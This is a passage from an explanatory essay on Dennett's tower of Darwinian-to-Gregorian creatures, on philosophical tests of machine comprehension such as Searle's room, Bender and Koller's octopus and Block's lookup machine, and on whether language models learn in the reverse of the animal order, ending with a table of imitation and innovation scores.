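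A simple circuit is enough for Humean learning. Suppose neuron A can make neuron C fire, and neuron B has only a weak connection to C. If the events that excite A and B usually happen together, B and C will often be active at the same time. If connections between neurons that are active together grow stronger, B will eventually be able to make C fire without A. The circuit doesn't need any signal of whether the outcome was good or bad.

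The distribution of the two abilities among animals fits this difference. Godfrey-Smith used a 2013 review of learning in invertebrates by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng. Researchers had found classical conditioning in most major groups, including in a nematode worm with 302 neurons, and there was one report of it in a sea anemone. They had found learning from the results of action in far fewer groups. Bees, crabs and crickets could do it, but the review listed no reports for spiders or wasps, although researchers had classically conditioned both. A missing report may only mean that nobody ran the right experiment. Some specialists also doubt that experiments can separate the two kinds of learning cleanly, since an animal could associate the experience of pressing a lever with food much as it associates a bell with food.

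If the pattern is real, every Skinnerian creature is also Humean, but many Humean creatures are not Skinnerian. This supports part of the tower, since the order runs from Darwinian to Humean to Skinnerian. It also counts against Dennett's claim that trial and error is behind every improvement, because the Humean animal picks up a pattern from its surroundings without trying anything out, and natural selection has already supplied a suitable response. Godfrey-Smith still agrees with Dennett that selection comes first, because natural selection produced the animals that learn this way.

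### Several roads out of trial and error

Godfrey-Smith thinks the tower turns into a network above the Skinnerian level. He describes four abilities that an animal might add to trial and error, and he sees no reason for them to come in a fixed order.

- **Carnapian creatures**, named after the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, learn abstract rules. Bees trained to choose the larger of two objects will choose the larger of a new pair, even when the smaller one looks more like the object that brought the reward in training.
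- **Pearlian creatures**, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, can see that one thing causes another and then bring about the cause themselves.
- **Tolmanian creatures**, named after the psychologist E. C. Tolman, make inner maps. Honeybees can find their way home after researchers disrupt the simpler methods they might use.
- **Mimetic creatures** copy what others do.

An animal might have some of these abilities without the rest. Godfrey-Smith suggests that bees may be able to map, abstract and imitate without a rich notion of cause, and that octopuses may map and imitate but have little use for abstraction. He accepts that researchers might find a single innovation that underlies several of the abilities.

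The case for separating Pearlian creatures from the others rests on an example in which wind shakes a branch and fruit falls. A Humean animal can learn to look for fruit when it feels the wind. A Skinnerian animal that happens to shake a branch and gets fruit can learn to do it again. A Pearlian animal only has to watch the wind do this once or twice before it shakes the branch on purpose.

In *Of babies and birds* (2014), Taylor, Cheke and colleagues tested this ability in two-year-old children and New Caledonian crows, which are famous for making tools. The crows learned to get food from a puzzle box some of the time. From what happened during training, a Pearlian creature should have worked out that another, untaught action would also work. The children who faced this kind of problem produced the new action, but the crows only repeated whatever had already brought them food, as Skinnerian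 creatures would.

Other researchers replied, in *Corvids create novel causal interventions after all*, that the team's conclusion was premature because of weaknesses in its method and theory. Taylor (2020) later reviewed the research on these crows and found growing evidence that they can't reason about causes they can't observe. But they are not simple trial-and-error learners either. In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows*, eight birds were given parts that were too short to reach some food. Four birds joined parts to make a tool that was long enough, and one made tools of three and four pieces. Reward for earlier attempts can't explain this, and the researchers suggested that the birds might be running simulations in their heads. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, three out of four birds chose an object to suit the apparatus they had seen somebody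 set up for later.

The numbers of birds are small. Still, if crows rehearse their actions mentally, they may be Popperian while failing a test of causal reasoning that toddlers pass. Godfrey-Smith suspects that causal reasoning is the natural route to inner rehearsal, but he allows that an animal could develop this ability in another way.

### How much must a Popperian creature do?

Whether crows or any other animals count as Popperian depends on the standard used, and Dennett's was low. He thought mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and even many invertebrates use general information about their surroundings to sort through their options before they act. If any animals rely on blind trial and error alone, he expected to find them among the simple invertebrates.

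Godfrey-Smith objects that on this definition a Humean creature would already be Popperian. An animal that was once sick after eating a red berry might avoid the next one because the smell makes it feel ill. Its experience has filtered its behaviour, but it hasn't considered what would happen if it ate the berry. The Popperian floor is a form of generate and test only if the animal generates an option and then assesses its likely consequences internally. People do this, and some mammals and birds may, but Godfrey-Smith doesn't think the evidence is clear for any other species.

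I think Godfrey-Smith is right about this.

The looser definition puts a fish and a chess player on the same floor. This obscures how an animal comes to foresee a result it has never experienced, which is the step that most needs explaining.

He also disputes Dennett's view that learning from others comes after inner rehearsal. Researchers have reported imitation in a tortoise, a stingray and, more controversially, an octopus. None of these animals is known for being social, and nobody has shown that they rehearse actions in their heads. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that much social learning is ordinary association that involves another animal. If so, it doesn't need its own floor in Dennett's tower.

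In a 1989 model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, an animal that copies its neighbours does better than they do if they all learn by trial and error, because it gets the right behaviour without making the mistakes itself. So copiers spread. But the environment changes from time to time, and as copiers become common, they increasingly copy one another's outdated habits. They stop spreading once they do only as well as the learners. The learners gain nothing from the copiers, so the average animal is then no better off than before anyone copied. Blind copying therefore can't account for the benefits that Dennett expected from culture. For those benefits, people also have to choose whom to copy, or improve on what they copy.

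### The missing transitions

Clatterbuck (2018) argued in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* that even if the floors are in the right order, Dennett hadn't explained how evolution got from one to the next. She did find his account of Skinnerian creatures fairly clear. On that account, neurons compete to form lasting connections, rewards preserve the connections that led to useful behaviour, and animals that find the right things rewarding leave more young.

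The Popperian step was much less clear to her. When a Skinnerian animal tries an action, the consequences show whether it works. A Popperian animal tries actions in its head, without those consequences, and she didn't see what selects among them. Dennett couldn't appeal to a little judge inside the brain, since he would then have to explain how the judge understood the options.

The step to Gregorian creatures raised a chicken-and-egg problem. Dennett thought words made human understanding possible, partly by drawing attention to things people would otherwise have missed. A child who keeps hearing "hammer" may start to notice what situations involving hammers have in common. But a word can only draw attention to a pattern the hearer can pick up. If human beings are special because they can grasp abstract relations, they may have needed that ability before words could help them much. Dogs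 and bonobos can live surrounded by human speech without benefiting from it in the same way.

Clatterbuck's argument presents Dennett with a dilemma. If Popperian creatures already comprehend, he should credit many animals with comprehension, which he was reluctant to do. If they don't, he has to show how adding words produces comprehension in minds that lack it.

Dennett conceded that he had "skimped" on the transitions, and he sketched an answer. He suggested that between blind trial and error and true rehearsal there are animals whose options come with a feeling attached. A possible action has a good or bad "smell", and the animal drops the ones that smell bad. His main example was the Garcia effect, in which a rat learns to avoid a food after only one bout of sickness. The rat learns faster than a purely Skinnerian animal, but an experimenter can easily fool it, and Dennett called its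 reaction a "cheap substitute" for a model with more comprehension. In *Kinds of Minds* he had used the same kind of rat to illustrate how Popperian creatures filter their options, so this brought him closer to Godfrey-Smith.

People use the easier substitute too. Dennett said many thinkers reject a hypothesis because they dislike its smell, without working out whether it is true. He thought creative thinkers learn to tolerate the bad feeling long enough to test the idea.

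Dennett held that early humans, like children today, could use words before they understood them, and that their understanding grew with use. In his view, cooperation and shared attention could have evolved alongside speech rather than before it. To explain why only humans took this path, he suggested that something about our ancestors' social life may have favoured labels with several uses, in addition to simple signals such as alarm calls.

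The sketch gives a plausible account of how an animal chooses when an option resembles something it has already suffered, but it works less well for new options. A bad feeling about the red berry helps an animal that has been sick from it, but an animal that has only seen the dead bird must first connect the bird's fate with its own. The feelings Dennett describes can lead the animal to reject a predicted outcome, but something else has to make the prediction. His answer on language has a similar gap, since gradual growth explains how understanding could increase without a sudden leap, but not why it increased so much more in one species. Dennett presented the reply as a sketch for others to fill in, not as a tested theory.

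### What the tower can be used for

The tower is most useful for asking what produced the options behind a particular competence, what rejected the bad ones, and who suffered from the mistakes. The answers help predict how the behaviour will change. Suppose growers breed a harmless version of the red berry. A population with an inherited dislike of red food may keep avoiding it for generations. An animal that learned from its own sickness may avoid it for life. A person who knows the berry was dangerous because of a poison can start eating it as soon as she learns the poison is gone.

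One creature can use several of these methods, so the tower doesn't rank minds. A person pulls her hand away from a flame by reflex, learns to ride a bicycle by trial and error, plans a journey in her head and gets the train times from a website. We also can't rank a whole species by its best ability, since a bee may do well at abstraction and a crow at making tools while each does badly at something else. Language models fit the scheme even less neatly, because they start with the written products of human culture.

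Researchers also have to be careful when they use the tower to judge an animal's abilities. The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan advised them never to explain behaviour by a higher faculty if a lower one would do, and Dennett has a similar rule about comprehension. The advice makes sense when the higher ability depends on the lower one, as learning from reward seems to depend on learning what predicts what. But if Godfrey-Smith is right, mapping, imitation and abstraction have no such order. If either a map or a copied habit would explain how a bee found a flower, Morgan's rule doesn't favour one explanation over the other, and only an experiment can decide.

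## What would count as comprehension?

An experiment can show that a bird or a machine understands something only if people agree on what counts as understanding, and philosophers disagree about that. Suppose a plumber tells you that your pipe burst because water expands when it freezes. You now know why it burst. Some philosophers think whether you also understand why depends on what you can do with the explanation. Others think such abilities are at best a sign of understanding, which also requires contact with the things words refer to, or the right kind of internal processing.

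### Understanding as a set of abilities

Dennett held that understanding comes in degrees and consists entirely of further competences. Someone who understands why a pipe burst can apply the explanation to a garden tap, explain it to a neighbour, notice when a handyman gets it wrong, and extend it to a case nobody has mentioned.

The philosopher Alison Hills gives a stricter list. She was writing about moral understanding, such as understanding why plagiarism is wrong, but the list fits the pipe just as well. Somebody who understands why it burst can:

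- follow another person's explanation of why it burst
- explain it in her own words
- work out, from the fact that water expands when it freezes, that a full pipe will probably burst in a frost
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case (if she learns that melted wax shrinks as it sets, she can tell that it won't burst the pipe)
- give the right reason when she hears that the pipe has burst
- give the right reason in a similar case, such as a bottle that cracks in the freezer

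Hills argues that knowledge is easier to pass on than understanding. You can know why the pipe burst because a reliable plumber told you. The abilities on her list that involve similar cases are the hardest to fake, since a good memory is enough for most of the others. Hills and Dennett agree that abilities matter, but she sets a minimum for understanding, while he would say that someone with half the list "sorta" understands.

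In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa objects that Hills's list is too narrow, partly because it leaves out first-hand experience. Somebody who has suffered an injustice may understand what was wrong with it before she can explain it. If Sliwa is right, a being can understand more than it can explain, and the lack of a good explanation is weak evidence that it doesn't understand.

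Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, turned the ability view into a definition an examiner could use. They define a subject by a set of questions and the probability of drawing each one. Each answer scores between 0 and 1, with 0 for a ridiculous one. A system understands the subject if its average score is above a pass mark, say 0.7, and the probability of a ridiculous answer is tiny, say below 0.001. "I don't know" can earn a high score when nobody knows the answer.

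The limit on ridiculous answers makes the exam long. Even an examiner who saw no ridiculous answers would need to ask about 3,000 random questions to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a thousand, since 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. Explanations shorten the exam, because a good explanation of one answer also answers many similar questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham judged that the language models of the time passed only in very narrow subjects, such as the capitals of countries. They also held that looking inside a system adds nothing useful to what can be learned from its answers. The thought experiments that follow all challenge some version of that idea.

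### The man in Searle's room

In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a stock of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, though the man doesn't know they are questions. He looks up the shapes in the rule book, copies out the shapes listed as the response and passes them back. The rules are so good that his replies read like a native speaker's.

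1. The man does everything that a computer does when it runs a program for answering questions in Chinese.
2. The man doesn't understand Chinese.
3. So running the program isn't enough to make anything understand Chinese.

Many critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. Other critics suggested putting the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs. Searle answered that the camera signals would reach the man as more symbols that meant nothing to him.

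Dennett called Searle's Chinese room an "intuition pump", a thought experiment that leads people to a conclusion by steering what they imagine. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991) he complained that Searle's readers picture a man shuffling a few slips of paper, see no understanding there, and assume that more of the same would make no difference. A program that could really hold a conversation in Chinese would need an enormous amount of knowledge about the world and about its own replies. Readers may also imagine the man working far faster than he could. If a language model needs a trillion arithmetic operations to produce one token, a man doing one operation a second would need more than 30,000 years, and nobody has a trustworthy intuition about what such a process would amount to.

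Dennett's other reply was that the same reasoning would count against brains, since neurons don't understand Chinese either. Searle answered that brains have causal powers that a program lacks, and that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anybody wet. But a simulated calculator really does add. Searle and Dennett disagree about whether understanding is more like rain, which a simulation doesn't produce, or more like addition, which it does, and the Chinese room thought experiment can't settle this.

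Searle's story shows that someone can carry out rules without understanding what they achieve, as Turing's clerks had already shown. It doesn't establish that the whole system the man is running lacks understanding. Once he has memorised the rules, the man can report that he doesn't understand Chinese, but Searle's critics dispute that he is the only candidate for understanding it. Dennett's replies are also inconclusive, because they give reasons to distrust Searle's intuition, not evidence that the room understands.

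### The octopus on the telegraph line

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller told a different story in 2020. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics, and it learns to predict how one of the speakers replies to the other. Then it cuts the cable and starts replying in that speaker's place.

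The octopus's replies are convincing while the messages are small talk. Even when the woman on the other island describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can reply that this is a cool idea. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller took meaning to be the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate. They concluded that a system that learns only from expressions can't learn their meaning.

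Millière and Buckner (2026) survey several replies in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Some philosophers hold that a word refers to something because of a chain of use that leads back to it, which is why a person can talk about Aristotle while knowing almost nothing about him. A model that learned the name from human writing might join the chain. Others hold that much of a word's meaning is its place in a network of related ideas, and text is a rich source of evidence about that network. "Perpetual motion machine", for example, is meaningful although no such machine exists. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states can come to represent the world if later training selects them for producing factually accurate answers.

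These replies support the claim that a chatbot's words have meaning more than the claim that it comprehends them. If the chain theory is right, a chatbot's word "ice" refers to ice, but so does the word of a child who repeats a remark about ice without understanding it. The network idea comes closer to explaining comprehension, because someone who knows how freezing, volume and pressure are related knows much of what is needed to understand why the pipe burst.

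The bear story is best read as a prediction that a system trained on text will fail when a new situation calls for knowledge of the world. The octopus would surely fail, since it has heard only two people's chat. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about bears, sticks and weapons, so the story gives little reason to expect it to fail at the same point. Many current systems also get more than text. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, notes that pretraining increasingly includes other kinds of data, and that a model connected to tools receives the results of its actions as new input. The octopus example is therefore good evidence that skill at small talk proves little about comprehension, but the stronger claim that form can never yield meaning depends on a theory of meaning that other philosophers reject.

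### The machine that looks everything up

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against the narrower claim that a thing is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anybody says to it. Block describes a machine that has this ability but plainly isn't intelligent. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, so his argument bears on understanding too.

A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is vast but finite. Block imagined a large, clever team listing every one in which one side's contributions make sense, perhaps basing that side's replies on what his Aunt Bertha would say, and storing the list in a machine. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats the search after each reply,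 using the whole conversation so far. Block said that the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", since a programmer would have thought of any clever pun it made.

Block compared it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves to use against the other. The games look brilliant, but they are no evidence that he can play. Block thought something could be intelligent without working as human beings do. He imagined Martians who behave like us but whose minds work very differently, and thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He also allowed that a machine that could learn and solve problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people had built it. His argument rules out only one kind of inner process.

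In his 1985 essay *Can Machines Think?*, Dennett argued that no machine could hold an open conversation by looking up stored replies, because the possibilities multiply so fast that only a system that works out its replies could cope. Suppose that a person has only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, and that the programmers store one reply to each possible sequence of remarks. They need a million replies for the second turn and 10⁸¹ for the twenty-seventh, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. So if something converses well about whatever we raise, we can infer that it isn't looking up its answers.

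Block's machine refutes a behavioural definition of intelligence, because a definition has to hold even for machines that nobody could build. It doesn't defeat Dennett's inference from behaviour, which only needs to hold for machines that somebody could build. Block said that his machine lacked the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, but admitted that he couldn't say much about what this richness was.

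Language models differ from Block's machine because they produce text that is nowhere in their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise. But they do memorise some passages word for word, so a model may look up one answer and work out the next. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compared a model that has memorised answers to a student who finds the answer key online. They suggested assuming that a model's success comes from memory and then looking for evidence against this, much as Lloyd Morgan advised people who study animals. Block's argument is therefore more useful as a warning about particular answers than about models as a whole.

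### How researchers divided

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, reported a survey that asked language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so the result is weak evidence of what the respondents thought of the models of 2022.

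People who credited the models with understanding pointed to the quality of the text and to high scores on standard tests. Sceptics pointed out that the models had no experience of the world, so a model could use the word "tickle" without ever having felt one. They also distrusted the tests. On one test of reasoning about arguments, a model called BERT came close to human performance by relying on clues such as the word "not". When researchers removed these clues, its score fell to the level of guessing.

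Mitchell and Krakauer described human understanding as based on concepts, which they defined as compact models of what causes what. Newton, for example, explained the planets' movements with one account of gravity, whereas Ptolemy had predicted their positions with a complicated system of circles. On this view, predicting well from a huge store of correlations is not the human kind of understanding. But they also asked whether a system that used such a store to do everything human understanding does should still be called "competence without comprehension", or whether it would have a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

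Four years later, Millière and Buckner still found the two sides starkly polarised. They traced much of the disagreement to rarely stated assumptions, for example about what reasoning is. Some philosophers say that a person reasons only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion, and by that standard the case for reasoning in language models is weak. Others require only a procedure that works the same way whatever the subject, and the evidence that language models have one is mixed but increasingly favourable.

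Millière and Buckner reject outright the argument that a model can't have sophisticated abilities because it only predicts the next token. The argument confuses what training rewarded with everything the trained system does, and it leaves out the later stages of training. They also warn that test scores can mislead, since a system can pass for the wrong reasons or fail because of a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested.

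Lin tries to get past the dispute by separating functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential kind that people have. He credits current models with a good deal of functional understanding in limited areas and no embodied understanding. This distinction clarifies the dispute but doesn't settle it, because Searle would say that the functional kind isn't understanding at all, and Dennett would say that experience and a body add to the same kind of understanding.

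### Is the slogan empty?

Dennett's view that comprehension is only more competence seems to undermine his phrase "competence without comprehension". A critic can argue that either comprehension is something beyond competence, and Dennett's account is wrong, or it isn't, and the phrase contrasts competence with itself.

A system can have the competence to do a task and lack the further competences that make up an understanding of it, just as there can be bricks without a wall. In the slogan "competence without comprehension", competence is the ability to do the task, and comprehension consists of the same system's higher-level abilities that concern the task, such as saying why a method works, noticing when it has gone wrong and changing it to suit a new case. If you type 312 × 480 into a calculator when you meant 312 × 48, it shows 149,760 with no warning. A child who is checking the answer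 and knows that 300 × 50 is 15,000 can see that something is wrong.

On this reading, calling a system "competent without comprehension" is incomplete unless the speaker also says which task it can do and which higher abilities it lacks. A digger wasp may have some understanding of feeding her larva and none of checking her burrow, so the phrase shouldn't be used to judge a whole animal or machine.

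Language models raise a further difficulty because explaining can itself be a lower-level skill. A model trained on thousands of explanations of burst pipes may produce another as easily as a birthday greeting. People do this too. A pupil may recite the rule for dividing by a fraction, which is to turn the second fraction upside down and multiply, and then turn the first one upside down. She can state the rule, but it doesn't control how she does the sums. So evidence of comprehension has to show that the higher abilities are connected to the lower ones.

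### What to look for

The behavioural half of this checklist takes the four abilities from Dennett's account and adds a check on each. The internal half draws on the tests that Millière and Buckner describe for deciding whether something inside a model represents a feature of the world or of a problem.

| Evidence | How to look for it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour** | | |
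| Applying | Alter a familiar problem so that the usual answer is wrong | The altered version was in the training data too |
| Explaining | Ask for the reason, then see whether the system's other answers fit it | It has memorised both the reason and the answers |
| Correcting | Let it make a mistake, or plant one, and see whether it finds and repairs it | The wording of the request gave the mistake away |
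| Extending | Supply a new fact or an invented rule and ask what follows | The invented rule resembles a familiar one |
| **Inside the system** | | |
| Information | See whether a simple program can read a feature of the problem from the system's internal activity | The information is present but the system never uses it |
| Use | Change that part of the activity and see whether the answer changes to match | The change disrupted something else as well |
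| Error | When the answer is wrong, see whether the internal state is wrong in the same way, and whether correcting it corrects the answer | The correction supplied the answer directly |
| Generality | See whether one procedure handles many different subjects | Several shortcuts happen to agree on the cases tested |

No single row of the table is enough to show comprehension, and a failure counts against it only if the examiner has ruled out distractions such as a confusing question. Leyton-Brown and Shoham would ignore the lower half of the table, but Block would insist on it because the upper half alone can't rule out his machine in principle. Bender and Koller would presumably also want to know how the system's words connect to the things they describe. Searle wouldn't accept even the whole table as proof, because he thought a program could do everything on it and still understand nothing.

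## Do language models learn in the reverse order?

The inversion thesis is the claim that language models take in the products of human culture first and learn from the results of their own actions only later. Animals went the other way, up the floors of Dennett's tower. Set out as an argument, the thesis runs:

1. In the history of animals, inherited behaviour came first, learning from consequences came later, and a large stock of culture came last.
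2. A language model's training starts with that stock, in the form of text.
3. Rewards for the model's own actions come later, and so does most of its practice at rehearsing an answer in written steps.
4. So a language model comes by these abilities in roughly the reverse of the order found in animals.

Step 2 only describes how engineers build the models. The argument could fail at step 1 if animals never followed a fixed order, or in the inference to step 4 if processing text is too different from acquiring a culture. The word "roughly" is needed because an exact reversal would end with inherited behaviour, and a model's training does not.

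### What each stage of training resembles

| Stage | What happens | What it resembles | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers choose the structure of the network and fill it with random values | Darwinian inheritance | The untrained network can't do anything useful |
| Pretraining | The model predicts human text, one token at a time | Gregorian in what it learns from, Humean in how it learns | Its guesses have no effect on what comes next |
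| Fine-tuning | The model trains on replies that people wrote or chose | Imitation | It has no say in whom it copies |
| Reinforcement learning from ratings | Training strengthens the choices that led to high ratings | Skinnerian learning | The reward is an opinion of the answer |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | An automatic check decides the reward | Skinnerian learning, with some Popperian rehearsal | Many tasks have no such check |
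| Use | The model works with people, documents and tools | Gregorian | Its parameters usually stay the same, whatever happens |

A language model starts with almost nothing like the skills animals are born with. A zebra runs after its mother a few minutes after birth, as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy pointed out in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), whereas an untrained network produces gibberish. The network does start with a structure, which the linguists Marc van Oostendorp and Roberta D'Alessandro call a "digital genome" in *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026). This structure determines how the network divides text into tokens, relates them to one another and passes them through its layers. It limits what the network can learn but supplies no particular skill.

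During pretraining, a model may process the advice not to eat red berries thousands of times before it has done anything that could count as an action. Learning from such a warning is Gregorian in Dennett's scheme, but the model learns from it as Godfrey-Smith's Humean creatures would, by picking up which things tend to follow which. If it predicts "blue" where the text has "red", the rest of the text stays the same, so the model doesn't learn what would have followed "blue".

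Reinforcement learning is different because the feedback depends on what the model did. If a model writes a program for sorting lists and it passes a checker's twenty tests, training strengthens the choices that produced the program, much as a pigeon repeats the peck that brought food. Karpathy regarded OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 as the turning points for this kind of training, according to extracts at hsu.cy (2025) from his review of the year. He also complained that developers build practice tasks close to the public tests, which is one reason he had lost trust in the scores. Unlike an animal, which is rewarded by whatever it happens to meet, a model is rewarded on tasks that somebody thought to check.

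Written reasoning resembles the Popperian floor. A model working on a maths problem may begin one approach, write that it leads nowhere, and start again. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro doubt that this amounts to foresight, because they think language models are still far from having an internal model of the world, though they cite one study that points the other way. The same model also both proposes the plan and criticises it, so a false belief behind the plan may survive the criticism. The order isn't neatly reversed here, because human text includes plenty of worked solutions in which people change their minds, so a model can imitate rehearsal before anybody rewards it for a correct answer.

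A trained model can still adapt within a conversation. If a user invents a rule for a card game, the model may follow it at once. Patel estimated that Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters holds some 35 million times as much information per token of the current conversation as per token of its training text. It trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves room for only about 0.07 bits per token, while it holds about 320 kilobytes for each token in the conversation. Karpathy compared what remains from training to a hazy memory of something you read a year ago, and the conversation to working memory. But learning the new card game normally doesn't change the model's parameters, whereas a rat that has been sick once keeps what it learned.

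### Ghosts and squirrels

Karpathy accepts that models start from the opposite end to animals, and thinks engineers had little choice. In his post *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), he describes language models as statistical distillations of human documents. He calls them ghosts and suggests they may be to animals what planes are to birds.

He thinks this partly because he tried starting with action and it didn't work. In OpenAI's early years he worked on agents meant to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He now thinks the project came far too early, because an agent that presses keys at random hardly ever earns a reward. If a task takes 20 correct clicks in a row, on pages with 50 places to click, a random agent succeeds about once in 10³⁴ attempts. An agent that picks the right place nine times out of ten succeeds about once in eight attempts, and rewards can improve it from there.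 Developers now train such agents on top of language models, which give them that head start.

Evolution gives animals a head start, so Karpathy calls pretraining a "crappy evolution", the version that engineers can carry out. Patel objected that evolution doesn't hand down much knowledge. Human DNA, at around three gigabytes, can't specify every connection in a brain, so it must mostly supply a way of learning. Karpathy replied that pretraining both fills the model with facts and builds general procedures for completing patterns, which let the model learn from a conversation. He suspects that models rely too much on the facts, and would like to remove some of them and keep the procedures.

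Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks language models start in the wrong place. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that a language model can predict what a person would say, but not what would happen. He also said that copying examples of correct behaviour isn't a basic way for animals to learn, and that they learn which events follow which and what their own actions cause. "Squirrels don't go to school," he told Patel, and he thought that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

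Sutton's distinction between what people say and what happens is less sharp than it sounds, because people write a great deal about what happens. To continue "She dropped the glass on the stone floor and it", a model has to predict what happens to the glass as well as the author's words. Lupyan and colleagues (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence*, argue more broadly that language contains ready-made abstractions developed by many minds over many generations. A child who learns the word "poisonous" gets a category that other people may have learned by getting sick. The paper concludes that a sufficiently powerful learner, biological or artificial, can recover a compressed model of the world from language, including much of its causal structure.

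This is a good reason to expect more than mimicry from a learner that starts with culture. We can't infer from it how much more to expect, because descriptions can be wrong or leave out what every reader already knows, and the model can't check them against the world during pretraining.

Sutton also complained that language models have no goal, so nothing makes one answer better than another. That is a fair description of pretraining, but when a model has to write a program that passes twenty tests, the tests make some answers better than others. When Patel raised mathematics, Sutton agreed that a model could have the goal of finding a proof. But he called mathematics a special case, because the consequences of assumptions can be computed, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned from experience.

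Sutton also argues from history that AI methods that learn from experience have always eventually outperformed those built on human knowledge, partly because researchers get attached to the knowledge they put in. He concedes that a system could in principle start with human knowledge and then learn from experience. In a follow-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but didn't lead civilisation to a dead end. Even if Sutton turns out to be right about which systems eventually perform best, learning in the reverse order would still have been a workable way to reach them.

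In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo and colleagues, including the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark, argue that language models lack something organisms get from having a body. Brains and language models both constantly generate predictions, they say, but an organism has to control the sensory results of its own movements to stay alive, so every action tests its predictions. They think genuine understanding depends on this testing, which generative AI lacks because it learns passively.

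*Predictive Minds* (2023) uses the same theory of the brain and argues that language models are not passive by nature. It says they lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the result, and that this loop might soon close. It has partly closed, since a model that runs its own program, receives an error message and fixes the fault has acted on something and registered the effect. However, the effect arrives as text, and the model's survival doesn't depend on it. That matters only if understanding requires the kind of consequences a living body faces, rather than consequences of any kind.

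### Could models still be on the ground floor?

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro place language models at the bottom of the tower. They are interested in how children learn grammar. In Dutch, for example, people often shorten *dat is* ("that is") to *das*, as in *das goed* ("that's good"), but never in *ik weet wat dat is* ("I know what that is"). No parent teaches this, and linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition have argued that children couldn't work it out from what they hear unless they were born with some knowledge of how languages are built. If a language model can learn such rules from text alone, perhaps children don't need inborn grammar.

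The two linguists answer that training a model should be compared to the evolution of a species, not to a child's learning. In their analogy, the random starting values supply variation, each adjustment is a small mutation, and the need to predict text is the selection pressure. Human ratings add another pressure, which they liken to sexual selection. On this view, the model is a Darwinian creature that has adapted to an environment made by Gregorian creatures but hasn't acquired their culture.

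The analogy is partly right. A model changes through a huge number of small corrections and is then more or less fixed, like an animal with only inherited habits. But training improves a single model through adjustments calculated to help, whereas evolution needs a population of competing variants. Their comparison of timescales is also weak. They estimate that one person would need 2,855 years of continuous reading to get through the text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. That is only about a hundred human generations, while by their own account human language took tens or hundreds of thousands of years to evolve. Models also learn short-lived facts, such as who won last year's election, which animals have to learn for themselves rather than inherit.

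The comparison between training and evolution can be tested. If training resembles evolution, a trained model should have something like the inborn grammar that Chomsky proposed for children. It should then learn an unfamiliar human language from relatively little text, and have as much trouble as people do with an artificial language that breaks the rules all human languages share. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) noted that no experimental work yet supported the comparison. A pass would have more than one possible explanation, since a model trained on a hundred human languages may have learned what they have in common.

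### A compass, a ruler and a teapot

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), Yiu, Kosoy and the psychologist Alison Gopnik argue that it is a mistake to think of language models as individual agents. They see them as cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries, which help people pass on what others have found out. On this view, a language model doesn't belong on any floor of Dennett's tower, although it can help its users reach higher ones.

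They distinguish transmission, which spreads an idea whether or not it is true, from the processes that check ideas against the world. Culture needs both, because somebody has to discover what everyone else copies. So they asked whether a system trained mainly on human writing could find a new use for a familiar object.

In one problem, a person has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The researchers tested imitation by asking which object goes best with the compass, and the right answer was the ruler. They tested innovation by asking which object could be used to draw the circle, and the right answer was the teapot, because its round base can be traced. They gave problems like this to 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. The models sometimes changed their answers when the options were reordered, so each model got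 every problem with the options in all six possible orders.

| | Imitation | Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

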